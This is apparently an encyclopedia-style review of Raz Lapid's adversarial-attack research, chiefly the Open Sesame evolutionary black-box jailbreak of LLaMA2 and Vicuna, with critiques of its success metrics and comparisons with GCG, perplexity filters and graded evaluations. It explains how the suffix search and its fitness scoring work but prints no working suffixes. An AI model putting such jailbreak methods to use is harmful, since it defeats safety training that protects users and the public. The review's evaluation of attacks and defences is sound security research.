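# Raz Lapid's Adversarial Attacks on AI Models and the Open Sesame Jailbreak

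## Raz Lapid's career and his first evolutionary attack

Raz Lapid is an Israeli computer scientist who works on the security of machine-learning systems. Many of his papers describe attacks, which alter an image, a recording or a piece of text so that a neural network misreads it or does something its developers trained it not to do. Several others are about detecting such attacks. Researchers know him best for *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models* (2023), which he wrote with Ron Langberg and Moshe Sipper. A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. Lapid, Langberg and Sipper used an automatic search, which needed only the models' replies, to find a single piece of text that worked as a jailbreak when added to many different requests. They wrote that they knew of no earlier attack that combined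 these properties, and the paper is known in jailbreak research for that claim.

Lapid's website lists three computer science degrees from Ben-Gurion University of the Negev: a bachelor's (2016–2020), a master's (2020–2021) and a doctorate (2021–2024). Sipper supervised the last two. His field is evolutionary computation, which applies inheritance, random variation and selection from biology to hard computational problems, as *A Melting Pot of Evolution and Learning* (Sipper, Elyasaf and colleagues, 2023) explains. Lapid's early papers reflect this training. In 2022 he and Sipper used an evolutionary search to build better image classifiers. They bred activation functions, the small formulas that artificial neurons apply to their inputs, in three separate populations for a network's input, hidden and output layers. Lapid's first attack came out the same year and used the same kind of search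 to attack classifiers.

During his doctorate, Lapid also worked with DeepKeep, a security company in Tel Aviv. *Open Sesame!* lists both affiliations, and his papers from early 2026 still list DeepKeep. His website now lists him as a Staff AI Security Researcher at Intuit, the American maker of tax and accounting software.

DeepKeep sells protection against the kind of attack that Lapid publishes. The Israel Innovation Authority's entry *deepkeep* describes tools for detecting attacks in real time, assessing vulnerabilities and hardening models, with finance, insurance and the car industry among the intended customers. Rony Ohayon, who founded the company in 2021, told Pulse 2.0 in the interview *DeepKeep* that it first secured object detection and facial recognition and later added language models. In April 2026, it launched a product that lets customers' security staff steer simulated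 attacks on their own AI applications, SiliconANGLE reported in *DeepKeep rolls out Vibe AI Red Teaming*. The company sells annual licences, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds. The European Union helps fund the platform, and CORDIS's *DeepKeep Safeguards AI Applications Across LLM, Vision, Spatial Sensing, Human-Machine Interaction* lists three of Lapid's papers among the project's publications. DeepKeep gains when customers worry about attacks, which is a reason to look closely at how each paper counts a success, though it is not evidence against any particular figure.

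Two of the three papers deal with language models. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) studied ordinary requests that make a model write very long responses, which raises costs and slows the service for other users. They ran 100 examples of each of nine kinds of request, four times over, on nine models with an output limit of 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A fixed reminder to be concise reduced the problem on most of the models. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) studied models that write by filling in masked words over several passes. Their main finding was that refusal in these models depends largely on one direction in their internal activations.

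Lapid states his public views briefly, in his papers. *Open Sesame!* ends with an "(urgent) call" for models that are "not only powerful but also ethically sound". Lapid and his colleagues ask researchers, developers and policymakers to work together. They describe better curation of training data and further work on adversarial training as promising, but test neither.

*An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances* (Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper, 2022) introduced QuEry Attack, Lapid's first evolutionary attack. In it, the three researchers complained that they had lost weeks "trying to run buggy software, chasing down broken links, issuing GitHub issues". They had also found that many authors compare their attack with earlier ones that assume a different kind of attacker or measure the size of a change differently. They asked colleagues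 to publish code that runs and to agree on common baselines. The paper's own comparisons have some of the same problems.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

An image classifier takes a picture and produces a score for each class it can recognise, such as cat, truck or teapot. Its answer is the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model gets it wrong. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong answer chosen in advance. QuEry Attack is untargeted, meaning any wrong answer will do, which is an easier task.

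The alteration has to be small for the attack to be meaningful, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by painting over the picture. Lapid and his co-authors set a bound on how much each pixel can change. Colour values in a digital image run from 0 to 255, and a bound of 6/255 allows each value to move up or down by at most six steps. This is an l∞ bound, which limits the size of the largest change but not the number of pixels changed.

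The difficulty of finding such an input depends on what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the model's full internals and can compute its gradient, a list of numbers giving, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise or lower a score. The attacker can then find an adversarial example mostly by following the gradient. A gray-box attacker has part of this knowledge, such as one component of a larger system. A black-box attacker sees only the model's output, and so has to send an input, read the output and try again. Each exchange is called a query, and the number of queries is the usual measure of how much effort an attack takes.

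An attacker without access to the gradient can train a substitute model, attack it with white-box methods and hope that the result transfers, meaning that it also fools the real target. Lapid and colleagues thought this was often ineffective because the substitute differs too much from the target and takes a lot of resources to train. Other black-box methods estimate the gradient from many queries. These are less effective against defences that obscure gradients, for example by compressing each image before the model classifies it.

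A genetic algorithm needs no gradients, only a way to measure how good a candidate solution is. It gives each candidate in a population a score, called its fitness. It then breeds new candidates from the better ones by recombining parts of two parents (crossover) and making random changes (mutation), and repeats the process over many generations. Other researchers had already used evolutionary methods against image classifiers. GenAttack evolved targeted attacks, and another method changed a single pixel but sometimes needed thousands of queries. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper wanted an untargeted attack that needed few queries.

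### How QuEry Attack works

The search starts from one correctly classified image and evolves altered copies of it. Each copy's fitness is

fitness = (score of the true class) − (highest score of any other class) + λ × (size of the change)

and lower is better. Suppose a picture of a cat scores 9 for "cat" and 6 for its nearest rival, "dog". The first two terms give 3. If an altered copy brings "cat" down to 7 and "dog" up to 6.5, they give 0.5, and the copy ranks higher than the original although the classifier still answers "cat". Once the difference drops below zero the classifier has changed its answer. This gradual measure gives the search something to work on before any candidate succeeds. With the class label alone, every failed candidate would look equally bad.

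The last term penalizes visible change, measured as the distance between the two images (the square root of the summed squared differences). The authors set its weight λ to 1. They added the penalty because most of their evolved images were at the limit of the pixel bound, and they preferred candidates closer to the original. The penalty affects only how candidates are ranked. The search stops when a candidate fools the classifier, whatever its fitness.

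The first population consists of 70 copies of the image, each overlaid with vertical stripes one pixel wide that shift the colours up or down by the maximum permitted amount. The stripes come from Square Attack, an earlier black-box method by Andriushchenko and colleagues, who had found that convolutional networks, the standard design for image classifiers at the time, are especially vulnerable to them.

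To breed the next generation, the algorithm first copies the best candidate unchanged. It then chooses each parent by drawing 25 candidates at random and taking the fittest. It lays out each parent's pixels in a row, picks two random points and swaps the pixels between them, producing two offspring. It makes a mutated copy of each offspring, then adds the first offspring and both mutated copies to the next generation. After 23 rounds, these additions and the unchanged candidate bring the population back to 70.

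Each mutation changes a square patch at a random position. For each colour channel, the algorithm adds or subtracts twice the bound throughout the patch, then clips the result to the permitted range, so every value in the patch ends at one extreme or the other. The schedule for the patch's size is again taken from Square Attack with little change. At first the patch covers a tenth of the image, or about ten pixels by ten on the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. The mutations become finer as the area halves after 40 queries, again after 200, after 800, and so on up to 32,000.

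Each candidate uses one query per generation. With 70 candidates and at most 600 generations, the attack can use up to 70 × 600 = 42,000 queries on one image. This limit applied to CIFAR10 and to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of full-size photographs, the attack could run for twice as many generations, which raised the limit to 84,000 queries.

QuEry Attack shares its starting pattern and basic move with Square Attack, a random search that works on one image at a time and keeps a change if it helps. Lapid and his co-authors added the population, the crossover and the distance penalty, so comparing the two methods largely tests whether those additions improve the attack.

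### What the tests found

Lapid and his co-authors attacked three well-known classifiers, Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and VGG-16-BN, on ImageNet and CIFAR10, and a small network of their own on MNIST. In every setting they used 200 randomly chosen images that the model had classified correctly. The attack success rate is the share of these images for which the attack changed the classifier's answer while staying within the pixel bound. The table gives the results at the tightest bound for each dataset.

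| Dataset and model | Bound | QuEry Attack: success, median queries | Square Attack: success, median queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 6/255 | 99.5%, 276 | 99.0%, 263 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 6/255 | 100%, 211 | 99.0%, 248 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16-BN | 6/255 | 100%, 77 | 100%, 86 |
| CIFAR10, Inception-v3 | 6/255 | 91.0%, 428 | 95.5%, 776 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet-50 | 6/255 | 99.0%, 565 | 87.0%, 449 |
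| CIFAR10, VGG-16-BN | 6/255 | 95.5%, 741 | 88.5%, 890 |
| MNIST, small network | 60/255 | 93.5%, 72 | 93.0%, 77 |

On ImageNet, QuEry Attack and Square Attack performed almost identically. The gap between 99.5% and 99.0% on Inception-v3 is one image out of 200, and Square Attack used slightly fewer queries there. On CIFAR10, QuEry Attack succeeded more often against two of the three models, by 12 percentage points on ResNet-50, while Square Attack did better against Inception-v3 but used more queries. These results don't fully support the paper's claim that its method is superior in both success and number of queries.

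Square Attack's CIFAR10 figures are also odd. Its success rate against Inception-v3 falls as the bound loosens, from 95.5% at 6/255 to 94.5% at 12/255, 92.5% at 18/255 and 89.5% at 24/255. A looser bound should make the attack easier, because every image within the tighter bound also lies within the looser one. QuEry Attack's rates on CIFAR10 rise or hold steady as the bound loosens. The most likely explanation is that something in the software or settings weakened Square Attack. If so, part of QuEry Attack's lead on this dataset comes from a weak baseline.

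The third method, AdversarialPSO, is a less useful comparison. It searches with a swarm of candidates instead of breeding them. Because of technical difficulties, Lapid and his co-authors could run its published code only against the models for which its developers had built it, which were Inception-v3 for ImageNet and the developers' own networks for CIFAR10 and MNIST. They copied those results into the rows for every other model and disclosed that they had done so. The table therefore lists a 94.5% success rate with 223 queries beside all three CIFAR10 classifiers at the tightest bound, although AdversarialPSO was not run against any of them. These figures don't establish that AdversarialPSO needs fewer queries than QuEry Attack, which used about two to three times as many, or that QuEry Attack has a higher success rate.

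Many of QuEry Attack's successes on ImageNet come from its starting images, before any evolution takes place. With the bound at 24/255, the median is a single query for all three models, and at 18/255 it is one or two. The first generation takes 70 queries, so wherever the median is 70 or less, at least half of the images fell to one of the initial random striped copies. That covers every ImageNet result at 12/255 and above, where the highest median is 22. Lapid and colleagues called the stripes highly potent and stressed the importance of a strong starting point. Evolution plays a larger role at the tightest bound, where 276 queries on ImageNet correspond to about four generations and the CIFAR10 medians correspond to between six and eleven. Even there, the typical image needs a tiny fraction of the query limit. The paper includes no test of the same starting images without crossover or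 without a population, so it does not isolate what the breeding contributes.

### Attacks on defended models

Lapid and his co-authors then attacked models with defences. Three of these defences alter the image before it reaches the classifier: JPEG compression, reducing the number of colour levels, and smoothing, which averages each pixel with its neighbours. All three can stop an attack that relies on gradients, because the attacker can no longer compute a useful gradient through the altered image. QuEry Attack doesn't use gradients, and at 6/255 on ImageNet it succeeded on 99.5% of images against each of the three. On CIFAR10 it succeeded on between 93.5% and 99.0%.

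The query counts are more surprising than the success rates, because two of the three defences reduced the number of queries the attack needed. Against Inception-v3 on ImageNet, the median rose from 276 without a defence to 311 with compression, but fell to 145 with fewer colour levels and 144 with smoothing. On CIFAR10, smoothing cut it from 428 to 6. Lapid and his co-authors had checked that the model still classified each image correctly after the alteration, but many of the altered images were probably so close to being misclassified that a slight change was enough.

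Adversarial training, in which developers add adversarial examples to the training data so that the model learns to classify them correctly, held up better. On an ImageNet model trained this way, QuEry Attack still succeeded on 93.5% of images at 6/255, but the median rose to 1,187 queries, more than four times the figure for the undefended Inception-v3, and Lapid and his co-authors had raised the query limit to 126,000. On an adversarially trained CIFAR10 model, the attack succeeded on 85.0% of images at 12/255 with a median of 487 queries. They reported no result for that model at 6/255. They took both models from RobustBench, a public ranking of hardened classifiers, and wrote that the attack "succeeds at breaking" them. RobustBench ranks ImageNet models at 4/255 and CIFAR10 models at 8/255, so the attack was allowed larger changes than the ranking uses. The experiment therefore shows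 that the protection has limits, but not that it fails within the range RobustBench tests.

Adversarial examples made for one model sometimes fooled another. Transfer worked best from ResNet-50 to VGG-16-BN, two networks of related design, with a success rate of 90.0% when changes to the image were bounded by 24/255 but only 28.5% at 6/255. From VGG-16-BN to Inception-v3, the rates were 59.0% and 12.5%. An attacker who must keep the changes small therefore cannot rely on transfer and needs access to the target model.

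QuEry Attack needs the raw score of every class, because its fitness function subtracts one score from another. Lapid and colleagues call a model that returns these scores a "light" black box and one that returns only the final answer a "dark" black box. Their attack works on the light kind. Many deployed systems show users only a label or a decision, and against those the search could not rank failed candidates without some other measure of fitness. Lapid and colleagues ended by saying that evolution still needed testing against a fully black-box model.

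## How the Open Sesame jailbreak works and what it reported

QuEry Attack relied on a classifier's raw scores, but a chatbot's users see only text. In *Open Sesame!*, Lapid and colleagues asked whether software could find a jailbreak using only that text, without access to the model's internals or the probabilities behind its words. They posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in September 2023 and presented it as a poster at a workshop of ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference. The journal *Applied Sciences* published a revised version in August 2024.

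At the workshop, Lapid and colleagues said their method was, to their knowledge, "the first automated universal black box jailbreak attack". "Automated" excludes the many jailbreaks people had written by hand. "Universal" means a single suffix has to work on many requests. "Black box" excludes *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023), which found universal suffixes using full access to a model. Maus and colleagues had already searched for adversarial prompts without such access, against both image and text generators. Lapid and his co-authors acknowledged that each ingredient of their method had appeared before and claimed only that the combination was new.

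### Scoring a reply that is only text

Like QuEry Attack, this search needs a way to rank candidates that fail. An attacker with full access can compute the probability that the model would open its reply with certain words of agreement, and then look for a suffix that minimizes

loss = −log P(agreeing opening | request + suffix)

An attacker who sees only text cannot compute this number.

Lapid and colleagues replaced the missing probability with a comparison of meanings. They used an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar contents lie close together. A separate neural network, the embedder, computes one embedding for the model's actual reply and another for a short target text, the opening of a reply that agrees to the request. The closer the two embeddings, the better the suffix. The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which for two lists of numbers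 a and b is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If the lists are drawn as arrows, the result is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The arrows' lengths don't affect the result. For example, the lists (1, 2) and (2, 4) have a dot product of 10 and lengths of √5 and √20, whose product is also 10, so their similarity is 1.

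The fitness of a suffix is the negative of this similarity, averaged over several requests, and the search tries to minimize it. A reply that partly engages with a request can now rank above a flat refusal. However, the measure favors replies that sound like agreement, whether or not they provide anything harmful. Lapid and his co-authors also borrowed a technique from hand-written jailbreaks by instructing the model to begin its reply in one of two set ways, depending on whether it had the answer.

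### One round of the search

A harmless task shows how the genetic algorithm proceeds. Suppose the target is the sentence "birds sing at dawn" and each candidate is a string of four words. A crude embedding simply counts how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. A string of four different words then has four entries of 1 and a length of √4 = 2, so the cosine similarity of two such strings is the number of words they share, divided by 2 × 2 = 4. The search might start with these four random candidates:

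| Candidate | Words shared with the target | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| birds sing under tables | 2 | 0.50 |
| cups fall near dawn | 1 | 0.25 |
| seven birds eat soup | 1 | 0.25 |
| green stones walk slowly | 0 | 0.00 |

To select a parent, the algorithm draws two candidates at random and takes the better one. If it draws the first and third, "birds sing under tables" wins. If it then draws the second and fourth, "cups fall near dawn" becomes the other parent. Crossover cuts both strings at the same random point, here after the second word, and swaps the ends. One offspring, "birds sing near dawn", scores 0.75, more than either parent. The other, "cups fall under tables", scores 0 and will probably leave no descendants. Mutation then replaces randomly chosen words with random words from the vocabulary. Most of these changes are useless or harmful, but changing "near" to "at" would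 complete the sentence.

The search in *Open Sesame!* takes the same steps with strings of 20, 40 or 60 tokens, initially drawn at random from the vocabulary. It keeps the best fifth of each generation unchanged. Its embedders are trained networks that respond to meaning as well as to shared words. The larger difference from the toy task is that the algorithm adds each candidate to a request, sends both to the chatbot and scores the reply against the target, so the candidate never has to resemble the target or make sense.

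### Fifty requests per candidate

A suffix that works on one request may fail on another, so Lapid and colleagues scored each candidate suffix on 50 requests drawn at random from a training set of several hundred. They redrew the requests in every generation. Testing every candidate on the full set would have been slow.

Drawing new requests each generation also favours suffixes that work across requests. A candidate may score well because it happened to get 50 easy requests, but if it survives into the next generation, the algorithm scores it again on a different 50. The algorithm therefore tends to drop suffixes that depend on a few particular requests.

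Each run lasted 100 generations with 10, 20 or 30 candidates, so the number of queries was

- 100 × 10 × 50 = 50,000
- 100 × 20 × 50 = 100,000
- 100 × 30 × 50 = 150,000

This is far more than the few hundred queries that QuEry Attack typically needed for an image, but the attacker only has to run the search once and can then add the finished suffix to any number of requests. White-box attacks also need many evaluations. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) gives the budget of Zou and colleagues' attack as 513,000 model evaluations across two models. The two counts aren't equivalent, because an Open Sesame query makes the model write out a reply. Lapid and his co-authors argued that their method suits real conditions, where attackers rarely have access to a model's internals. But an attacker would have to send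 a commercial service at least 50,000 harmful requests, most of them with meaningless text attached, and its operator might well notice.

### The experiments and their results

The requests came from Harmful Behavior, a dataset of 520 requests that Zou and colleagues had published with their attack. Lapid and colleagues used 70% of them (364) to evolve the suffix and the other 30% (156) to test it, and averaged the results over two random splits. Because the test requests were not used in the search, success on them is evidence that a suffix is universal across requests, at least for the kind in this dataset.

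Lapid and his colleagues attacked two chatbots, each with about seven billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. One was LLaMA2-7b-chat, which Meta had trained to behave acceptably using human ratings of its replies. The other was Vicuna-7b, a version of LLaMA that its developers had trained further on about 125,000 conversations shared by chatbot users. They tested each model with every combination of three population sizes, three suffix lengths and three embedders, or 27 settings per model.

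The evolved suffixes succeeded on 90.7% to 98.4% of the test requests for Vicuna and 95.5% to 99.7% for LLaMA2, depending on the setting. Without a suffix, the rates were 0.6% for Vicuna and 16.3% for LLaMA2. A reply counted as a success if it opened with the expected words of agreement and contained none of a short list of refusal phrases.

The settings made little difference. The embedder known as MPNet had the highest average on both models, but on LLaMA2 it led the next best by less than a tenth of a percentage point. (Two of the printed averages for Vicuna are wrong. The individual results for the other two embedders, BGE and MiniLM, average about 95.0% and 94.3%, where the paper has 94.0% and 95.0%. The journal version repeats both errors.) A larger population didn't help much either, as the averages over the nine settings at each size show:

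| Candidates per generation | Queries | Vicuna-7b | LLaMA2-7b-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 | 94.8% | 98.2% |
| 20 | 100,000 | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| 30 | 150,000 | 94.7% | 98.5% |

Tripling the number of queries did not change the success rate on Vicuna and raised the rate on LLaMA2 by only 0.3 points. The smallest search may therefore have been larger than necessary, but it is unclear by how much, because the paper compares evolved suffixes only with no suffix. It reports no results for random strings of the same length, which would separate the effect of evolution from the effect of attaching any gibberish to a request. Lapid and his co-authors wrote that a good suffix takes more than adding random tokens, but they inferred this from the variation in success rates between models. The tests of QuEry Attack had a similar gap in their comparisons.

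They also tried the suffixes, without evolving them further, on larger, 13-billion-parameter versions of the two chatbots. The suffixes succeeded on 72.1% to 86.8% of test requests with the larger Vicuna and on 85.9% to 97.8% with the larger LLaMA. The paper doesn't report how often these two models complied without a suffix, so it is again unclear how much the suffixes contributed.

All four models belong to one family. One of the paper's two anonymous reviewers at *Applied Sciences* thought a universal jailbreak "might be too broad and ambitious", since developers train their models on different data, and asked why results from LLaMA and Vicuna should generalize. Lapid and colleagues replied that their method is generic and that any language model could be used. In the published version, they conceded that differences in training data could limit how universal a suffix is. They also defended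 their choice of models by citing the models' "distinct architectural and training characteristics", although the same passage describes Vicuna as a fine-tuned LLaMA. The training did differ, but the experiments don't show that the search works on a model from outside this family.

Lapid and colleagues also left out the best-known chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard, whose makers had invested heavily in resisting attacks. A figure caption in the journal version nevertheless refers to "leading commercial models". The paper notes that even white-box attacks scored low against ChatGPT and Bard, but adds that "today's resilience might very well not hold tomorrow".

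### Gibberish and perplexity filters

Lapid and his co-authors conceded that results might differ for other models and other kinds of prompt. They also listed as a limitation that anyone can see the added text, which consists of what they called "garbage" tokens. This would be a serious flaw in an image attack. Software can check the prompts that reach a chatbot, but people usually don't, as Jain and colleagues pointed out, so visible text matters less there.

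Lapid and colleagues suggested three countermeasures but tested none of them. One was to make models more sensitive to long prompts. Their own results give little support for this, because the shortest suffixes, at 20 tokens, had the highest average success rate on both models (96.2% on Vicuna and 98.9% on LLaMA2). Another was to have a second language model look for the garbage tokens. Later evidence for adding a second check is encouraging. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that a separate content filter, which looks for harmful material instead of gibberish, catches many jailbreaks that succeed against a model alone, though it can also flag harmless historical or medical discussions that contain alarming words.

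The third suggestion was to measure perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity is low for fluent prose, where each word is fairly predictable from the words before it, and higher for a string of unrelated tokens. A perplexity filter flags any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a set threshold.

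For this idea, Lapid and his co-authors cited *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023), which used GPT-2, an older open model, to measure the perplexity of prompts with adversarial suffixes. Their perplexity was extremely high, but some ordinary prompts also scored high enough to cause false alarms. Jain and colleagues measured both effects on five small chatbots, using suffixes made by Zou and colleagues' method. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain harmful request in their dataset, so that only the suffix could trigger the filter. At most 1% of the prompts with suffixes got through, but the filter also stopped an average of about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% when it checked them in chunks of ten tokens. Jain and colleagues considered that too many to discard and proposed passing flagged prompts to other defences.

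An attacker who knows about the filter can try to evolve text that is both effective and fluent. Jain and colleagues added fluency to the attack's objective, but the attack became no more effective than an unaltered request before it could reliably pass the filter that checks text in chunks. Open Sesame's suffixes would probably do even worse against that filter, because the search starts from random tokens and its fitness measure doesn't reward fluency.

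Perplexity filters are much less useful against jailbreaks written in normal language. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of prompt-screening defences, the perplexity detector flagged none of the 3,000 records at any of five thresholds, although 346 were successful jailbreaks. Automatic searches can now produce fluent text too, and these attacks can match the overall perplexity of ordinary prompts, as Alshaalan and Rodrigues noted in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026). Their detector instead tracks the model's uncertainty from token to token and looks for a sustained rise, ignoring the isolated spikes that an unusual word can cause.

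## What the Open Sesame success rates show, and how other jailbreaks compare

Open Sesame's suffixes succeeded on more than 90% of the test requests in every setting, but those figures depend mainly on how each reply began. Lapid and colleagues checked only whether a reply opened with one exact phrase of agreement and whether it contained any of five refusal phrases. Nobody graded whether the rest of the reply was harmful, accurate or on topic. Readers can't check this because the paper prints only the start of each reply to keep sensitive text out.

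In one of the printed replies, Vicuna agrees to a dangerous request but then describes ordinary pest control with a bacterium used in farming. Lapid and colleagues included this reply in their evidence that the suffixes had breached the model. Long suffixes may make such replies more common. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024), which describes another automatic search for suffixes, notes that suffixes of about 60 tokens often made a model agree at first and then answer an unrelated request. A third of Open Sesame's settings used suffixes of that length.

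The rule can also miss successes, since it counts a reply that complies but opens with different words as a failure. One figure in the workshop version shows three Vicuna replies to requests with a suffix, and two of them comply without using the set phrase. As written, the rule would have counted both as failures, along with the pest-control reply, whose opening differs from the phrase by one word. The software may have applied a looser test than the one the paper describes.

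Requiring replies to begin with set words affects the baseline most, which was 0.6% for Vicuna and 16.3% for LLaMA2. Lapid and colleagues concluded that LLaMA models seem less robust than Vicuna, but later work points the other way. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent the same two chatbots 50 requests from the dataset Lapid and his co-authors used. With no attack, LLaMA2 refused every request, while 30% of Vicuna's replies contained no refusal phrase. Vicuna therefore probably complied with far more than 0.6% of the plain requests in the Open Sesame tests, but without the required opening. If so, part of the rise to over 90% came from Vicuna changing the first words of its replies and not their substance.

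### How far phrase matching overstates success

Many jailbreak papers have relied on similar rules. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that existing evaluation methods significantly overstated how well jailbreaks worked, compared with human judgment. Their alternative, StrongREJECT, scores the content of a reply:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness − 2) / 8

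Refusal is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if not, while specificity and convincingness are each rated from 1 to 5. A reply that doesn't refuse and rates 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 3/8, or 0.375.

Nguyen and colleagues used the language model Qwen3-30B to grade replies by these criteria and counted scores above 0.5 as successes. They compared the resulting success rates with those from phrase matching for eight attacks on three models. The attacks included GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which is Zou and colleagues' white-box method; AutoDAN, which evolves fluent prompts; and PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request. The average success rate across all attacks and models was 68.3% with phrase matching and 26.8% with the StrongREJECT criteria. The table gives some results for the two chatbots that Lapid and his co-authors also attacked.

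| Attack | LLaMA2, phrase matching | LLaMA2, graded | Vicuna, phrase matching | Vicuna, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 30% | 24% |
| Translation | 92% | 2% | 100% | 6% |
| GCG | 34% | 18% | 90% | 34% |
| AutoDAN | 4% | 0% | 100% | 64% |
| PAIR | 88% | 8% | 96% | 34% |

The largest gap came from translating the requests into languages with little training data. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of Vicuna's replies to this attack and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

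These results can't be used to correct Open Sesame's success rates. Lapid and his co-authors required an agreeing opening as well as the absence of refusals, which is stricter than the phrase matching in the table. Nguyen and colleagues also had not validated their grader against human labels, and a third method, a trained classifier, sometimes disagreed sharply with that grader. Still, a 98% success rate based on opening words could mean a much lower rate of useful harmful answers, and nobody has published the grading needed to determine that rate.

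### The missing control

The reported figures do not separate the effect of the suffix from the effect of the instruction about how to begin a reply. The search rewarded replies that resembled the agreeing opening in that instruction, and the success rule checked for the same opening, so some of the success may come from the instruction alone. The results table labels its baseline only "no attack", so it is unclear whether those requests included the instruction.

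Testing random suffixes of the same length, with the same instruction, would show how much the evolutionary search added to the success rate. If random suffixes succeeded on 20% of requests, the search would account for most of the other 70 or more percentage points, but if they succeeded on 90%, it would have added very little.

Random text can weaken refusals. In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega, Huang and colleagues (2024) made random changes to prompts, tested them on 17 models, and found that trying 25 random versions of a prompt could significantly improve the chance of bypassing a model's safety training. But an attacker who makes 25 attempts needs only one to work, while Open Sesame relies on a single suffix, so this doesn't mean that one random string would have a success rate near 90%.

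Other researchers have run this control for different attacks. *Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (2025) tests suffixes meant to mislead language models that grade text. It compares them with random suffixes of equal length and with the same tokens in shuffled order, to see whether the tokens' content and order matter. In *Mask-GCG* (2025), Mu, Ying and colleagues found that most tokens in a GCG suffix contributed significantly to its success, although they could remove a minority without weakening the attack. Nobody knows whether most tokens in Open Sesame's suffixes also contribute.

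Open Sesame's results on the two larger chatbots make the control more important. On the larger Vicuna, suffixes from the smaller Vicuna succeeded on an average of 78.1% of requests over the 27 settings, and suffixes from LLaMA2 on 79.0%. On the larger LLaMA, the averages were 94.5% for suffixes from Vicuna and 92.3% for those from LLaMA2. The success rate depended on the target and hardly at all on the model used for the search. If the search had adapted suffixes to the peculiarities of one chatbot, they should have worked better on that chatbot's larger version, but in both cases suffixes from the other chatbot did slightly better. Perhaps the search found weaknesses that all four models share, or perhaps the instruction, or gibberish of any kind, caused most of the successes.

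### Which kind of universality the tests support

The tests are better evidence that the attack is universal across requests than across models. Keeping the test requests out of the search was the right design, but the dataset contains duplicates and near-duplicates, which is why Nguyen and colleagues used a cleaned subset of 50. A random split of the original 520 requests probably puts close variants of some requests in both the search and test sets, which makes the test easier than it looks.

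Lapid and colleagues wrote that suffixes from one model transfer successfully to another, but every transfer figure they published is for one of the two larger chatbots. Neither the workshop nor the journal version reports results for moving a suffix directly between Vicuna-7b and LLaMA2-7b-chat, the two models in the main experiment.

A journal reviewer doubted the word "universal". Lapid and colleagues assured the reviewer that any language model could be used, but they did not add a third one to the search experiments. The same reviewer suggested measuring how often harmful outputs occurred, how severe they were, or users' reports of harm. In response, Lapid and colleagues added a paragraph that restated the phrase rule. The reviewer accepted the revision, and the journal published the paper about three weeks after receiving it.

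### GCG and the claim to be first

GCG appeared in late July 2023, less than six weeks before Open Sesame. It requires full access to a model. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) notes that making a suffix work on many requests also takes a lot of computation.

Lapid and his co-authors did not compare their attack with GCG experimentally, because they considered the assumptions too different and the black-box setting harder and more realistic. But both chatbots they attacked are open models, so they could have run GCG on them to measure how much lower an attacker's success rate is without gradients.

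Their argument about realism also needs a qualification, because a GCG attacker needs the internals of some model, but not necessarily those of the target. TechTalks' *Why universal adversarial attacks against LLMs are cause for concern* (2023) reported that the suffixes could transfer to closed systems, including ChatGPT and Bard. An attacker could therefore compute a suffix on a freely available model and try it on a commercial one, without sending the tens of thousands of requests that Open Sesame would need.

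This works much better on some targets than on others. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested transferred GCG suffixes on 100 harmful requests and had a trained judge model grade the replies. They counted a request as a success if any of up to 15 attempts worked, and gave plain requests the same number of attempts.

| Target model | Plain requests | GCG suffixes |
|---|---|---|
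| Vicuna | 83% | 100% |
| LLaMA2 | 7% | 42% |
| Llama 3 | 22% | 40% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 99% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 2% |

On Claude Sonnet 4, the suffixes did slightly worse than no attack, but the model was still vulnerable to another jailbreak. In the same tests, an attack that disguises the request in readable text succeeded on 60% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and 98% of those to GPT-4o, with up to 36 attempts.

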